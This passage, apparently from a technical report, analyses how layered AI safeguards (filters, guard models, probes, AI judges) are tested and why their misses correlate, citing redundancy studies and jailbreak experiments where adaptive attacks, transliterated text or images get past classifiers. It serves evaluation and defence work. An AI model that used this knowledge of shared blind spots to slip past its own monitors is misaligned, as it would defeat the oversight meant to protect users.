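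Li divides all possible combinations into regions. For each region, the program calculates the lowest possible reliability and the highest possible probability of results at least as good as the observed one. It discards a region only if these values rule out a worse combination that is consistent with the tests. The reported limit covers all the remaining regions, so stopping early makes it lower than necessary but never too high. In four problems with one or two components, the program came within 0.00001 of the ideal limit in at most 280 milliseconds. Li hasn't tested it on larger systems, and the main unsolved problem is the amount of computation needed for many components.

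Faster shortcuts need checking. Harris and Soms proved in 1980 that, for small numbers of failures, the worst combination in a parallel system has equal expected numbers of failures in all components. For larger numbers, they relied on calculations and a large-sample argument. In *Theory and counterexamples for confidence limits on system reliability* (1991), they published counterexamples to several results in the field, including some of their own. In their examples with two components that must both work, the results still held at the confidence levels used in practice.

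### Shared test sets and shared graders

A tester might save work by running the same 1,000 inputs through all three layers. The Bonferroni bound stays valid because it doesn't require separate samples. Buehler's bound of 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ relies on independent test results, but it also stays the same if the layers' misses are independent and the inputs are a random sample, because the results are then independent even on shared inputs.

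When layers share a test set, a mistake in it can affect every layer's result. Suppose 2% of test sets contain only outdated attacks that any layer would catch. Three separately sourced sets would all be useless in only 8 cases in a million, but a single shared set would be useless in 2% of cases. All three layers would then catch every attack in the test, regardless of how good they are.

If each layer's test is sound but the results might be linked, the tester can still use the bound of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ after three clean tests, because its derivation uses only the chance that one bad layer passes its own test. This figure bounds only the product of the miss rates, which is the stack's failure rate only if misses are independent.

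A shared grader causes similar problems. If it overlooks one miss in five, each layer's bound rises by a quarter and the product rises by a factor of 1.25³, or nearly 2. Three separate graders with the same weakness would have the same effect. Sharing a grader makes a difference when a grader might be entirely useless. If a shared grader never notices a miss, the tester has no bound. If only one of three separate graders fails this way, the tests of the other two layers still support a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ by Buehler's method, with the affected layer counted as missing everything.

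Doubt about the grader also uses up part of the 5% error allowance. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out that clean tests support less confidence when there is doubt about the grader or about whether the test cases are representative. If a type of grader is useless in 2% of evaluations, only 3 of the 5 percentage points remain for bad luck in the tests, and the bound for the three-layer stack rises from 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. If it is useless in 5% of evaluations or more, no number of clean tests can support a 95% claim.

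British regulators dealt with a two-layer version of this problem in the early 1990s, when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The reactor has a software-based protection system and a simpler hardware one, and either can protect the plant. The software was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review concluded that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because the hardware system could support a stronger claim. Later tests supported the revised figure with high confidence. Bishop and colleagues point out that during licensing it was unclear how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident they needed to be.

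They treat confidence as an expert's degree of belief, which matters when the figure goes into a larger risk calculation. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a stack fails less than once in a billion inputs, and knows nothing more about the remaining 5%. In the worst case, the stack always fails if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next harmful input could then be as high as 5%, and lowering the one-in-a-billion bound further would hardly change it.

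## Which kind of independence does the product need?

The product bounds calculated so far apply to the stack only if the layers' misses are independent. Engineers also use "independent" to describe how they draw tests and how they build layers, but a stack can have both of those kinds of independence without having independent misses.

### Tests, builders and misses

Tests are independent if the tester draws each input without regard to the others. Each layer's bound relies on this independence, but independent tests don't make the layers' misses independent of each other.

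Layers are independently built if their developers work separately, for example at different companies. This prevents some shared weaknesses, such as a bug in copied code. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that early developers of redundant software mostly took independence to mean that the teams did not communicate, and assumed that independent failures would follow.

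Misses are independent if the probability that a layer misses an input doesn't depend on which other layers miss it. Only this property justifies multiplying the miss rates.

Separate developers can easily build layers that miss the same inputs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of transliterated text in Telugu, an Indian language, which neither the input classifier nor the output classifier can parse. Suppose one harmful input in 1,000 is of this kind, and all three layers miss only these inputs. Each layer then has a miss rate of 0.1%, and multiplying the three rates gives a failure rate of one in a billion. The stack actually fails on one harmful input in 1,000, which is a million times as often. If each layer were tested on a separate sample of 1,000 harmful inputs, all three would still pass without a miss about one time in 20.

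### Correlation and the joint miss rate

For two layers, a single number describes how far the joint miss rate is from the product. Let each layer's miss indicator be 1 if it misses an input and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the two indicators gives 1 only when both layers miss, so the average of this product over all inputs is the joint miss rate. The covariance of the indicators is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. Dividing it by the indicators' standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives the miss correlation ρ. Rearranged, this is

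joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, state this identity for AI safeguards and note that multiplying miss rates assumes ρ = 0. The identity is exact, but it requires both layers to evaluate the same input, which they don't if the first layer rewrites a prompt before passing it on.

When both layers have the same miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, the joint miss rate is about (1 + ρ/p) times the product of the two miss rates. The table shows the effect of a correlation of 0.01.

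| Miss rate of each layer | Product | Joint miss rate with ρ = 0.01 | Joint rate divided by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.09% | 1.09 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million | 11 in a million | 11 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 million | 101 in 100 million | 101 |

A correlation of 0.01, which researchers in many fields would treat as zero, matters here because the product shrinks with the square of the miss rate, while the correlation term shrinks only in proportion to the miss rate. At a miss rate of 0.1%, each layer misses 1,000 inputs in a million. On average, both layers would miss the same input once in that million if they were independent, and 11 times with ρ = 0.01. The ratio in the last column is the smallest c for which the layers meet the condition that Mobileye's researchers called c-approximate independence. If the layers improve while their correlation stays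 the same, c has to grow.

A low correlation can mean complete overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that ρ cannot reach 1 if the two miss rates differ. Yang gives the highest possible value as √(p₁(1 − p₂)/(p₂(1 − p₁))), where p₁ is the smaller rate. With miss rates of 0.1% and 10%, the maximum is 0.095. At this value, the weaker layer misses everything the better one misses, so it adds nothing to the stack.

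With three layers, multiplying the miss rates can give the wrong answer even if every pair of layers is uncorrelated. Suppose each layer misses 0.1% of inputs and any two layers both miss one input in a million, as under independence. If the third layer misses every input that the other two both miss, the stack fails once in a million inputs instead of once in a billion.

Correlations between AI safeguards can be far above 0.01. Two of the AI judges in Yang's study each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. They missed 5.2% of the actions in common, while the product of their miss rates is 1.1%.

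### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Layers that share no code or training data can still have correlated misses if some inputs are hard for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this effect in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied a method in which several teams each write a program for the same task and the computer uses the majority's answer.

Let θ₁(x) and θ₂(x) be the probabilities that the two layers miss an input x. If a layer is a language model that judges text, this probability can reflect verdicts that vary from run to run. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, it reflects uncertainty about which program a team will write, so θ(x) is the share of possible programs that fail on x.

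Suppose that for any given input, the layers miss independently, so that both miss x with probability θ₁(x)θ₂(x). The joint miss rate is the average of this over all inputs. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the averages of θ₁ and θ₂ are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. Therefore

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both programs come from the same population, so θ₁ and θ₂ are the same function and the covariance is its variance. That variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

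They illustrate the effect with two coins. Under some conditions each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under others with probability 0.6. If the two kinds of conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of tosses instead of 25%.

The effect is much larger when misses are rare and a few inputs cause most of them. Suppose 1% of harmful inputs are hard, and each layer misses a hard input with probability 0.5 and an easy one with probability 0.001. Within each class, the layers miss independently. Then

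miss rate of each layer = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.006,

joint miss rate of two layers = 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0025.

The second layer misses only 0.6% of all harmful inputs, but it misses 42% of those that get past the first layer, because the first layer's misses are mostly hard inputs. The joint miss rate is therefore about 70 times the product of the two layers' miss rates, which is 0.000036.

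A third layer of the same kind lowers the failure rate from one in 400 to one in 800, while the product falls to one in 4.7 million. Each further layer catches only half of the remaining failures. Getting the failure rate below one in a million takes 14 layers, compared with three if the misses were independent. If the developers eliminated all misses on easy inputs, each layer's miss rate would fall by 17% and the product for two layers by 30%, but the joint miss rate would hardly change.

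Eckhardt and Lee found a similar gap with milder assumptions. In one of their examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would reduce that rate by more than five orders of magnitude. In their model, the vote reduces it by about two orders of magnitude, and getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs instead of five.

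The tests of the three-layer stack can also fail to reveal such a pattern. Suppose only 0.1% of harmful inputs are hard, and each layer independently misses half of these and catches everything else. There is then a 22% chance that all three tests of 1,000 inputs find no misses. The stack fails on one harmful input in 8,000, while even the most cautious product bound is one in 15 million.

Eckhardt and Lee's result holds for the average over all pairs of programs that teams might write. A particular pair can do better, for instance if the two programs never fail on the same input. The covariance formula still applies to two finished programs if each is deterministic. Littlewood and colleagues show that each program's θ is then 0 or 1 for any given input, and the covariance is that of the two failure indicators, as in the correlation identity.

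### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program to analyse simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

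Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 such inputs, given how often each program failed. The difference was 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

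Some combinations were much worse than these totals suggest. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 inputs that version 8, from Virginia, failed on. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared 0.3 on average. The correlation between their failures was 0.59, the highest value possible with their unequal failure rates. Versions 7, 12 and 14, which also came from both universities, failed together on all 71 inputs that version 7 failed on, so a stack of the three would have been no more reliable than version 7 alone. The stack's failure rate would have been about 1.7 million times the product of the three versions' failure rates.

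The students' mistakes fit the idea that some parts of a task are hard for everyone. In a questionnaire, they gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts were most difficult, and about half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested whether the angle between them was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs. A shared mistake did not always cause many joint failures. Four students wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, but that fault made two or more programs fail together on only eight inputs.

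The experiment covered one task and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for other applications. But they noted that the student with the most experience in real-time software had also made several of the shared mistakes. Proponents of the method criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

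Redundancy still helped on average. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three of these programs were about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some three-program systems did worse than some single programs. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for life-critical software, experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at very low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

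### Layers with different weaknesses

Developers can try to choose layers that tend to fail on different inputs. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different methods. The functions θ₁ and θ₂ can then differ, and the covariance can be negative. When it is negative, the programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

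Suppose 1% of harmful inputs are hard for the filter because the text is disguised, and a different 1% are hard for the output classifier because the harm in the answer depends on context. As before, each layer misses its hard inputs with probability 0.5 and all others with probability 0.001. Each layer's overall miss rate is the same as in the earlier example, but the joint miss rate is now 1.1 in 100,000, less than a third of the product.

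That advantage depends on keeping the two sets of hard inputs almost separate. If 1% of the inputs that are hard for the filter are also hard for the classifier, the joint miss rate equals the product. If 5% are, it is almost four times the product. This is still far less than 70 times, so choosing different kinds of layers can be worthwhile even when it doesn't achieve independence.

Littlewood and Miller's model also supports spreading a stack's layers evenly across methods. With five layers and three equally good methods, a 2-2-1 split is better than 3-1-1. This advice depends on the methods being equally good. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a second program with very different weaknesses can still make the system worse if it is much less reliable than the alternative.

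They also question whether different sensors make whole systems fail independently. A camera and a radar have different physical weaknesses, but the people who write the software that interprets their data may find the same situations hard. The people who build a rule layer and an AI judge could likewise find the same cases hard.

Negative correlation is possible in practice, at least in an artificial setting. Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from two sets of experimental data. The correlation was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in an experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case contrived, and the calculation needed 13 programs of one kind and 29 of the other, a sample that a company with one filter and one classifier doesn't have.

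Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe independence as a single point on a spectrum between never failing together and always failing together. If two layers each miss 0.1% of inputs, the rate at which both miss the same input can be anywhere from zero to 1,000 times the product of their miss rates. Littlewood and Povyakalo think that even if developers achieved a negative correlation, the developers could hardly be certain of it for a particular pair.

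Engineers sometimes hope that cautious estimates of each part's failure rate will make up for some correlation between the parts. Littlewood and Povyakalo describe a safety system with two channels, either of which could protect the plant. The engineers claimed failure rates of one in 10,000 and one in 100 and multiplied them to get one in a million. They believed both estimates were pessimistic enough to cover a modest dependence between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this uses caution about the failure rates to offset optimism about independence without measuring either.

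Such caution can cover only a weak correlation between the channels. Suppose both channels are ten times better than claimed, so that the product of their true failure rates is one in 100 million and the claim of one in a million has a hundredfold margin. The better channel fails on one demand in 100,000, and the other on one in 1,000. If the other channel also fails on one in ten of the demands where the better one fails, the joint failure rate is one in a million and the margin is gone, even though the correlation between the channels is only about 0.01.

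### When the product errs on the side of caution

Positive correlation doesn't always make a product too optimistic. A stack fails only if all its layers miss, but many systems are chains in which every part has to work. To estimate how often a chain works, engineers multiply the parts' success rates. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* contains a proof that, for two parts,

probability that both work = product of the success rates + Cov,

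probability that both fail = product of the failure rates + Cov,

with the same covariance in both lines. Parts that tend to fail together also tend to work together. Positive dependence therefore makes the product of success rates too low, which is the safe direction for a chain, and the product of failure rates too low as well, which is the dangerous direction for a stack.

The two errors have the same absolute size but very different consequences. Suppose two parts each fail 1% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5. As a chain, they fail 1.5% of the time, while the product of success rates implies 2%. As a stack, they fail 0.5% of the time, while the product of failure rates is 0.01%. Multiplying therefore overstates the chain's failure rate by a third and understates the stack's by a factor of 50.

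When failures are correlated, adding voters to a majority vote can make it less reliable. Eckhardt and Lee consider a set of inputs on which 60% of programs fail. The more programs vote, the more likely the wrong answer is to win on these inputs. Adding a layer to a stack can't increase misses, because the new layer can catch harmful inputs that the other layers miss but can't release one that another layer has stopped.

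For harmless inputs, however, the user gets an answer only if every layer lets the request through. If three layers each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, together they block 5.9% if their false alarms are independent, but only 2% if they all block the same requests. A developer who assumes independence for layers with similar weaknesses will therefore overestimate false alarms and underestimate misses.

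## What inputs should each layer be tested on?

A layer's miss rate depends on the inputs used to measure it. If a tester measures a layer on inputs it would never receive in the finished stack, the result doesn't belong in the product of the layers' miss rates, even if their misses are independent.

It is easy to test a layer on the wrong inputs. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) placed a text classifier in front of two chatbots and gave it 100 harmful requests that an attack method had reworded to hide their meaning. The classifier blocked 28 to 30 of the reworded texts, which are what it would receive in use, but 98 of the original plain requests. Its miss rate was therefore about 70% on the reworded texts and 2% on the plain requests, so multiplying the layers' miss rates using the 2% figure gives a result about 35 times too low. The reference code they examined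 can't represent this difference because it stores only one version of each prompt and passes it to every stage. They found the same gap in four other published test programs.

The form of the input matters as much as the wording. The same classifier blocked all 100 plainly worded harmful requests when they arrived as text and none when they arrived as images, because it reads only text.

### The chain rule

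Later layers in a stack receive only what the earlier layers let through. Suppose a filter misses 100 of 10,000 harmful inputs and the output classifier then misses 40 of those 100. The stack has failed on 40 of 10,000 inputs, or 0.4%, which is the filter's 1% times the classifier's 40%. For three layers,

joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂|₁ × p₃|₁₂.

Here the conditional miss rates are p₂|₁, layer 2's miss rate on the inputs that layer 1 missed, and p₃|₁₂, layer 3's miss rate on the inputs that both earlier layers missed. The formula is the chain rule of probability. It is exact for any kind of dependence between layers, because the denominator of each factor cancels the numerator of the one before it. If every conditional miss rate equals that layer's miss rate on all harmful inputs, the formula reduces to p₁ × p₂ × p₃.

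*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers that decide whether an AI agent has permission for an action. Of 448 unauthorised requests, a small language model wrongly approved 261 and a specialised safety model approved 12. With the two in sequence, 11 got through. The safety model's miss rate was 2.7% on all unauthorised requests but 4.2% on those the small model had approved. Multiplying the two models' miss rates on the full set predicts about 7 wrong approvals instead of 11.

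In the opposite order, 12 requests get past the safety model and the small model approves 11 of them, a conditional miss rate of 92%. The order changes the factors but not their product, as long as each reviewer judges the same request and can only allow or refuse it.

Bensalem and colleagues apply the chain rule to their care robot, which has separate checks for its plan, its surroundings and its movements. Their Bound B4 is

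P(safe) = P(check 1 works) × P(check 2 works, given that check 1 did) × P(check 3 works, given that checks 1 and 2 did).

B4 multiplies success rates, while the same rule for a stack of safeguards multiplies miss rates. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, B4 gives 0.857, while the checks' separate success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 would give 0.787. B4's result is higher because the first check is supposed to remove plans that would cause problems later. In a stack, the inputs that get past the first layer are often harder, which tends to raise the later layers' miss rates.

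The paper also calculates P(safe) with a second exact formula and gets 0.826. The two results should agree but don't, because the assumed inputs contradict each other. The conditional success rates imply that the first two checks both fail 4.3% of the time, while the second calculation assumes 2%. Conditional rates are evidently hard to guess, and they are also hard to measure for AI agents, because each step depends on earlier ones and the records aren't independent draws. Bensalem and colleagues call this an open problem. An error of four percentage points in the second factor alone would lower their result from 0.857 to 0.821.

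### What testing on survivors costs

A tester can measure the second layer's conditional miss rate by running harmful inputs through the first layer and testing the second on those the first missed. Suppose the first layer is a filter that misses 100 of 10,000 harmful inputs, and the second is a classifier that stops all 100. Those 100 tests without a miss bound the classifier's conditional miss rate at 2.95% with 95% confidence. Multiplying this by the filter's observed 1% miss rate gives about 3 × 10⁻⁴, the same bound as 10,000 tests of the whole stack without a miss.

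The match occurs because the filter's miss rate, p₁, cancels out. With n inputs, about np₁ get past the filter to the classifier, so the bound on the classifier's conditional miss rate is about 3/(np₁). Multiplying by p₁ gives 3/n. A better filter lowers p₁, but it also leaves fewer inputs for testing the classifier, which raises the classifier's bound.

This calculation treats the filter's miss rate as known, although 1% is only an estimate. If the tester splits the 5% error allowance between the two layers, the bounds are about 1.2% for the filter and 3.6% for the classifier, and their product is 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. The tester gets a tighter bound by counting failures of the whole stack. None of the 10,000 harmful inputs got through, which supports a bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴.

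A third layer behind these two would not tighten the bound, because no test input reached it. The three-layer example has this problem one layer earlier. The filter stopped all 1,000 of its test inputs, leaving no survivors to test the rule layer on. If the filter's true miss rate is 0.1%, the tester needs about a million harmful inputs to collect 1,000 survivors. The rule layer's 1,000 tests without a failure used fresh inputs, so they are weak evidence of how it handles the few inputs that get past the filter.

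Testing later layers only on survivors, the inputs that got past every earlier layer, saves runs of those layers. If a filter check costs one cent and a human-graded test of the classifier costs one euro, running both on all 10,000 inputs costs 10,100 euros. If 100 inputs survive the filter, running the classifier only on those reduces the total to 200 euros and gives the same bound for the stack. An ordinary whole-stack test saves the same runs if it stops at the first layer that catches the input.

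The order of the layers affects the size of the saving. In the study by Jing and colleagues, the first reviewer received 1,215 requests, most of them authorised. With the small language model first, the second reviewer judged 917 of the 1,215. When the safety model was paired with a larger language model, the two made 1,815 reviews in total with the safety model first and 1,973 with the larger model first. The final decisions were the same in either order.

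### Producing survivors directly

Testing layers separately takes fewer harmful inputs than testing the whole stack only if the tester can produce inputs that get past the filter without searching for them among ordinary test inputs. Suppose the filter has missed 100 of 10,000 inputs, and the tester then produces 1,000 more that all get past it. If the classifier stops all 1,000, its conditional miss rate is at most 0.37% at 97.5% confidence. Multiplying this by the filter's bound of about 1.2% gives a bound of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for both layers together. This takes 11,000 inputs, whereas reaching the same bound by testing the whole stack would take about 67,000 inputs with no failures.

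This bound holds even if the layers' misses aren't independent, but only if the 1,000 inputs are a fair sample of what the filter misses in use. Suppose one in ten of the filter's real misses is in a language that the classifier can't process, and the tester's collection contains only English text. The classifier may then stop all 1,000 inputs, although 0.1% of harmful inputs get past both layers in use, more than 20 times the bound. Red teams, whose job is to find ways past a safeguard, can supply many inputs that the filter misses, but they tend to reuse whatever has worked before.

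Engineers can produce such samples with subset simulation, a method they have used for over two decades to estimate how often structures fail. They draw random cases, keep the 10% closest to failure, and make small random changes to them, rejecting any change that moves a case back past the cutoff for that 10%. They then select the closest 10% again and repeat until they reach actual failures. The estimated failure rate is the product of the shares kept at each step. According to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), estimating a rate of one in 100,000 this way takes about 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for direct sampling with an error of about 10%.

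Researchers have begun to use the idea on language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar method that discards the cases below each threshold, copies the rest and varies the copies. The difficult part is generating new cases with the right probabilities, which *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) describes as not trivial in general. For a stack of safeguards, the tester also needs a score that shows how close an input came to getting through, which a pattern rule with only a yes-or-no output doesn't provide.

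Wang and colleagues replace a handmade score with one learned from examples. They applied it to a guard model's internal activations, and their estimates of the rate of successful attacks were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. Their method needs labelled failures, and a tester whose layers have never missed anything has none.

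Their statistical guarantee also limits how much the estimate can overstate the true failure rate, but a safety bound needs an upper confidence bound, which limits how much the estimate can understate it. The guarantee is that, with 95% probability, the estimate stays below 20 times the true rate.

The tester must also be able to write down the starting distribution, because otherwise small random changes will not preserve the right probabilities. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) construct such a distribution by turning random numbers into prompts using a second language model's vocabulary. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could then estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates for the same tested model varied with the choice of second model, so they present their results as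 a common basis for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

### Seven safeguards, tested separately and together

When attackers tailor their prompts to each layer, the separate tests no longer share any inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied this case with 100 harmful behaviours, each a kind of harmful request that an attacker can word in many ways. They distinguish three quantities:

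- how often the same behaviours get past two layers when the attacker writes a separate prompt for each layer
- how often two layers miss the same prompt
- how often an attacker gets past the assembled stack.

None of these determines another. For example, an attacker might defeat each of two layers on every behaviour, using prompts that the other layer would catch. Both layers would then be vulnerable on every behaviour, but no prompt would get past both.

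Their stack protected Vicuna-7B, an older open chatbot. It gave harmful answers to only 7% of plainly worded harmful requests but was easy to defeat with tailored prompts. The stack had seven safeguards: a filter for improbable text, a simple statistic for unusual tokens, a guard model trained to recognise harmful content, two probes that read the chatbot's internal activations, an added instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a vote among the chatbot's answers to several slightly altered copies of the prompt. An automated search tailored prompts to each safeguard. The researchers repeated the experiment three times, which gave 300 attempts per safeguard.

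Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded in 74% of attempts. The guard model alone lowered this to 3%, and the vote alone lowered it to 65%. With any one of the other five, the rate stayed between 72% and 75%. Because the guard model accounted for almost all of the protection, Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a stack of the other six. The attack succeeded on 57.3% of behaviours, compared with 64.7% for the best of the six alone.

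They compared these results with an estimate from the separate tests, the share of behaviours on which every layer had failed. For the six layers, this estimate was 47.3%. Because it is based on recorded shared failures, it already includes any tendency of the layers to fail on the same behaviours. Multiplying the six separate rates gives only about 14%. The table also lists this product for each stack they tested.

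| Stack | Product of separate rates | Overlap of separate failures | Assembled stack | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 0.4% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Text filter and token statistic | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 55% | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and added instruction | 55% | 67% | 76% | 73% |
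| Token statistic and vote | 48% | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The product is so low partly because each rate describes the chatbot together with one safeguard, so multiplying all six counts the chatbot's own refusals six times. Six safeguards that did nothing would each have a rate of 74%, and multiplying those rates would give 16%, even though the true combined rate would still be 74%. A tester who wants to multiply has to treat the chatbot as a separate layer and count its refusals once.

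Every assembled stack except the full one also failed more often than the overlap; the full stack failed too rarely for a comparison. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but the randomness of the search could explain much of it. Two runs against the unprotected chatbot each succeeded on about 74% of behaviours, with a correlation of 0.62 between their results. Both runs would then succeed on the same behaviour only about 67% of the time, which is a 7-point gap without any safeguards, about the same as for the pairs. With six runs, it is more likely that at least one fails by bad luck, and the overlap counts each such failure as protection.

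The same comparison could not show whether particular safeguards share weaknesses. Excluding the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and none was clearly higher than the 0.62 between two runs with no safeguard. Differences in how easily an attacker could elicit each behaviour from the unprotected chatbot accounted for 71% of the average correlation. The easily elicited behaviours resemble the inputs that are hard for every program in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

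Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 tailored prompts to measure how often layers miss the same prompt. The text filter and one of the probes blocked none of them, so both passed on the chatbot's own answers. This gave them a correlation of exactly 1, which could be mistaken for an identical blind spot. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always running the same prompts without any safeguard as well, to see which layers have any effect.

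That advice proved useful when they repeated the experiment on Llama 2, a chatbot that refuses more readily. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because the chatbot would have refused most of those prompts anyway. The probe's 64% block rate was therefore a poor guide to its conditional miss rate on the prompts that the chatbot would have answered. The six-layer stack failed on 6.3% of behaviours, almost five times the overlap of 1.3% and no better than the 5.3% of its best layer.

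These rates depend on an automated grader, which sometimes refused to judge an answer. A second grader resolved these cases. Counting the refusals as safe answers would have lowered the attack's measured success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. A human who checked 618 answers, most of them difficult, found more successful attacks than the graders had. Grading errors of this size are too small to explain the difference between 3% and 74%, but they matter when comparing the weaker safeguards with each other.

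### Layers that change each other's inputs

The reviewers in the permission study could only allow or refuse a request, so one reviewer's decision didn't change what the next one read. Jing and colleagues could therefore use stored decisions to work out the result for any sequence of reviewers. This method doesn't work for a layer that rewrites a prompt, adds an instruction or changes how the chatbot generates its answer.

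Alotaibi and Ahmed saw the effect most clearly in false refusals. They tested seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts, and individual safeguards left between 8% and 39% of the prompts unanswered. Sixty prompts went unanswered in at least one test, which implied a false refusal rate of 60% for the stack. The assembled stack refused 83%, made up of those 60 prompts and another 23 that had been answered in all seven separate tests.

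Assuming independent refusals would have predicted a rate of 81%, which is close to the measured rate, but the assumption was wrong. When tested separately, the safeguards refused the same prompts much more often than independent ones would, and the assembled stack also refused prompts that none of them had refused alone. The added instruction changes the context in which the chatbot reads a prompt, and the vote replaces the prompt with altered copies, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The probes then read internal activations that these layers have already affected. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the separate tests implied a refusal rate of 90%, but the assembled stack refused all but two.

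Interactions between layers can also make a stack miss more attacks. A later layer might recognise an attack in its original wording but not after an earlier layer has rewritten it. The chain rule still holds in such a stack if the tester measures each conditional miss rate on what the earlier layers pass on, with the layers ordered and configured as in the finished system. Testing the later layer on the original prompts would instead measure how often it misses attacks in their original wording. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same seven safeguards in a different order as a different system.

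### Attackers who respond to the layers

A fixed miss rate describes inputs from a fixed distribution, but an attacker can choose inputs after seeing how the layers respond. If one harmful input in a billion gets past the whole stack, random tests will almost never find it, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly, and the stack will fail nearly every time. Changing the attack method can also change the miss rate considerably. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model let through 3% of attacks from one kind of search and 19% from another that made about a thirtieth as many attempts. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that stopped nearly all attacks of a fixed kind failed in about one episode in three once the attacker adapted. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 50% against defences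 that had done well on fixed tests, though on only 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that defences with near-zero failure rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Replacing a weak layer may not help for long, because the attacker can search again for inputs that all the layers miss.

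## Do AI safeguards miss the same inputs, and can testing rule that out?

A developer can try to measure independence between layers, rather than assume it, by giving them the same harmful inputs and counting how often they miss together. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that several protections are no better than one if they all fail under the same conditions. In tests, AI judges miss many of the same inputs. Fixed rules and AI judges seem to share far fewer misses, but the available tests are too small to show that their misses are independent.

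### Rules and AI judges

Yang ran the rule layer and four AI judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models) on the same 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block. No attacker adapted to the layers, unlike in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments.

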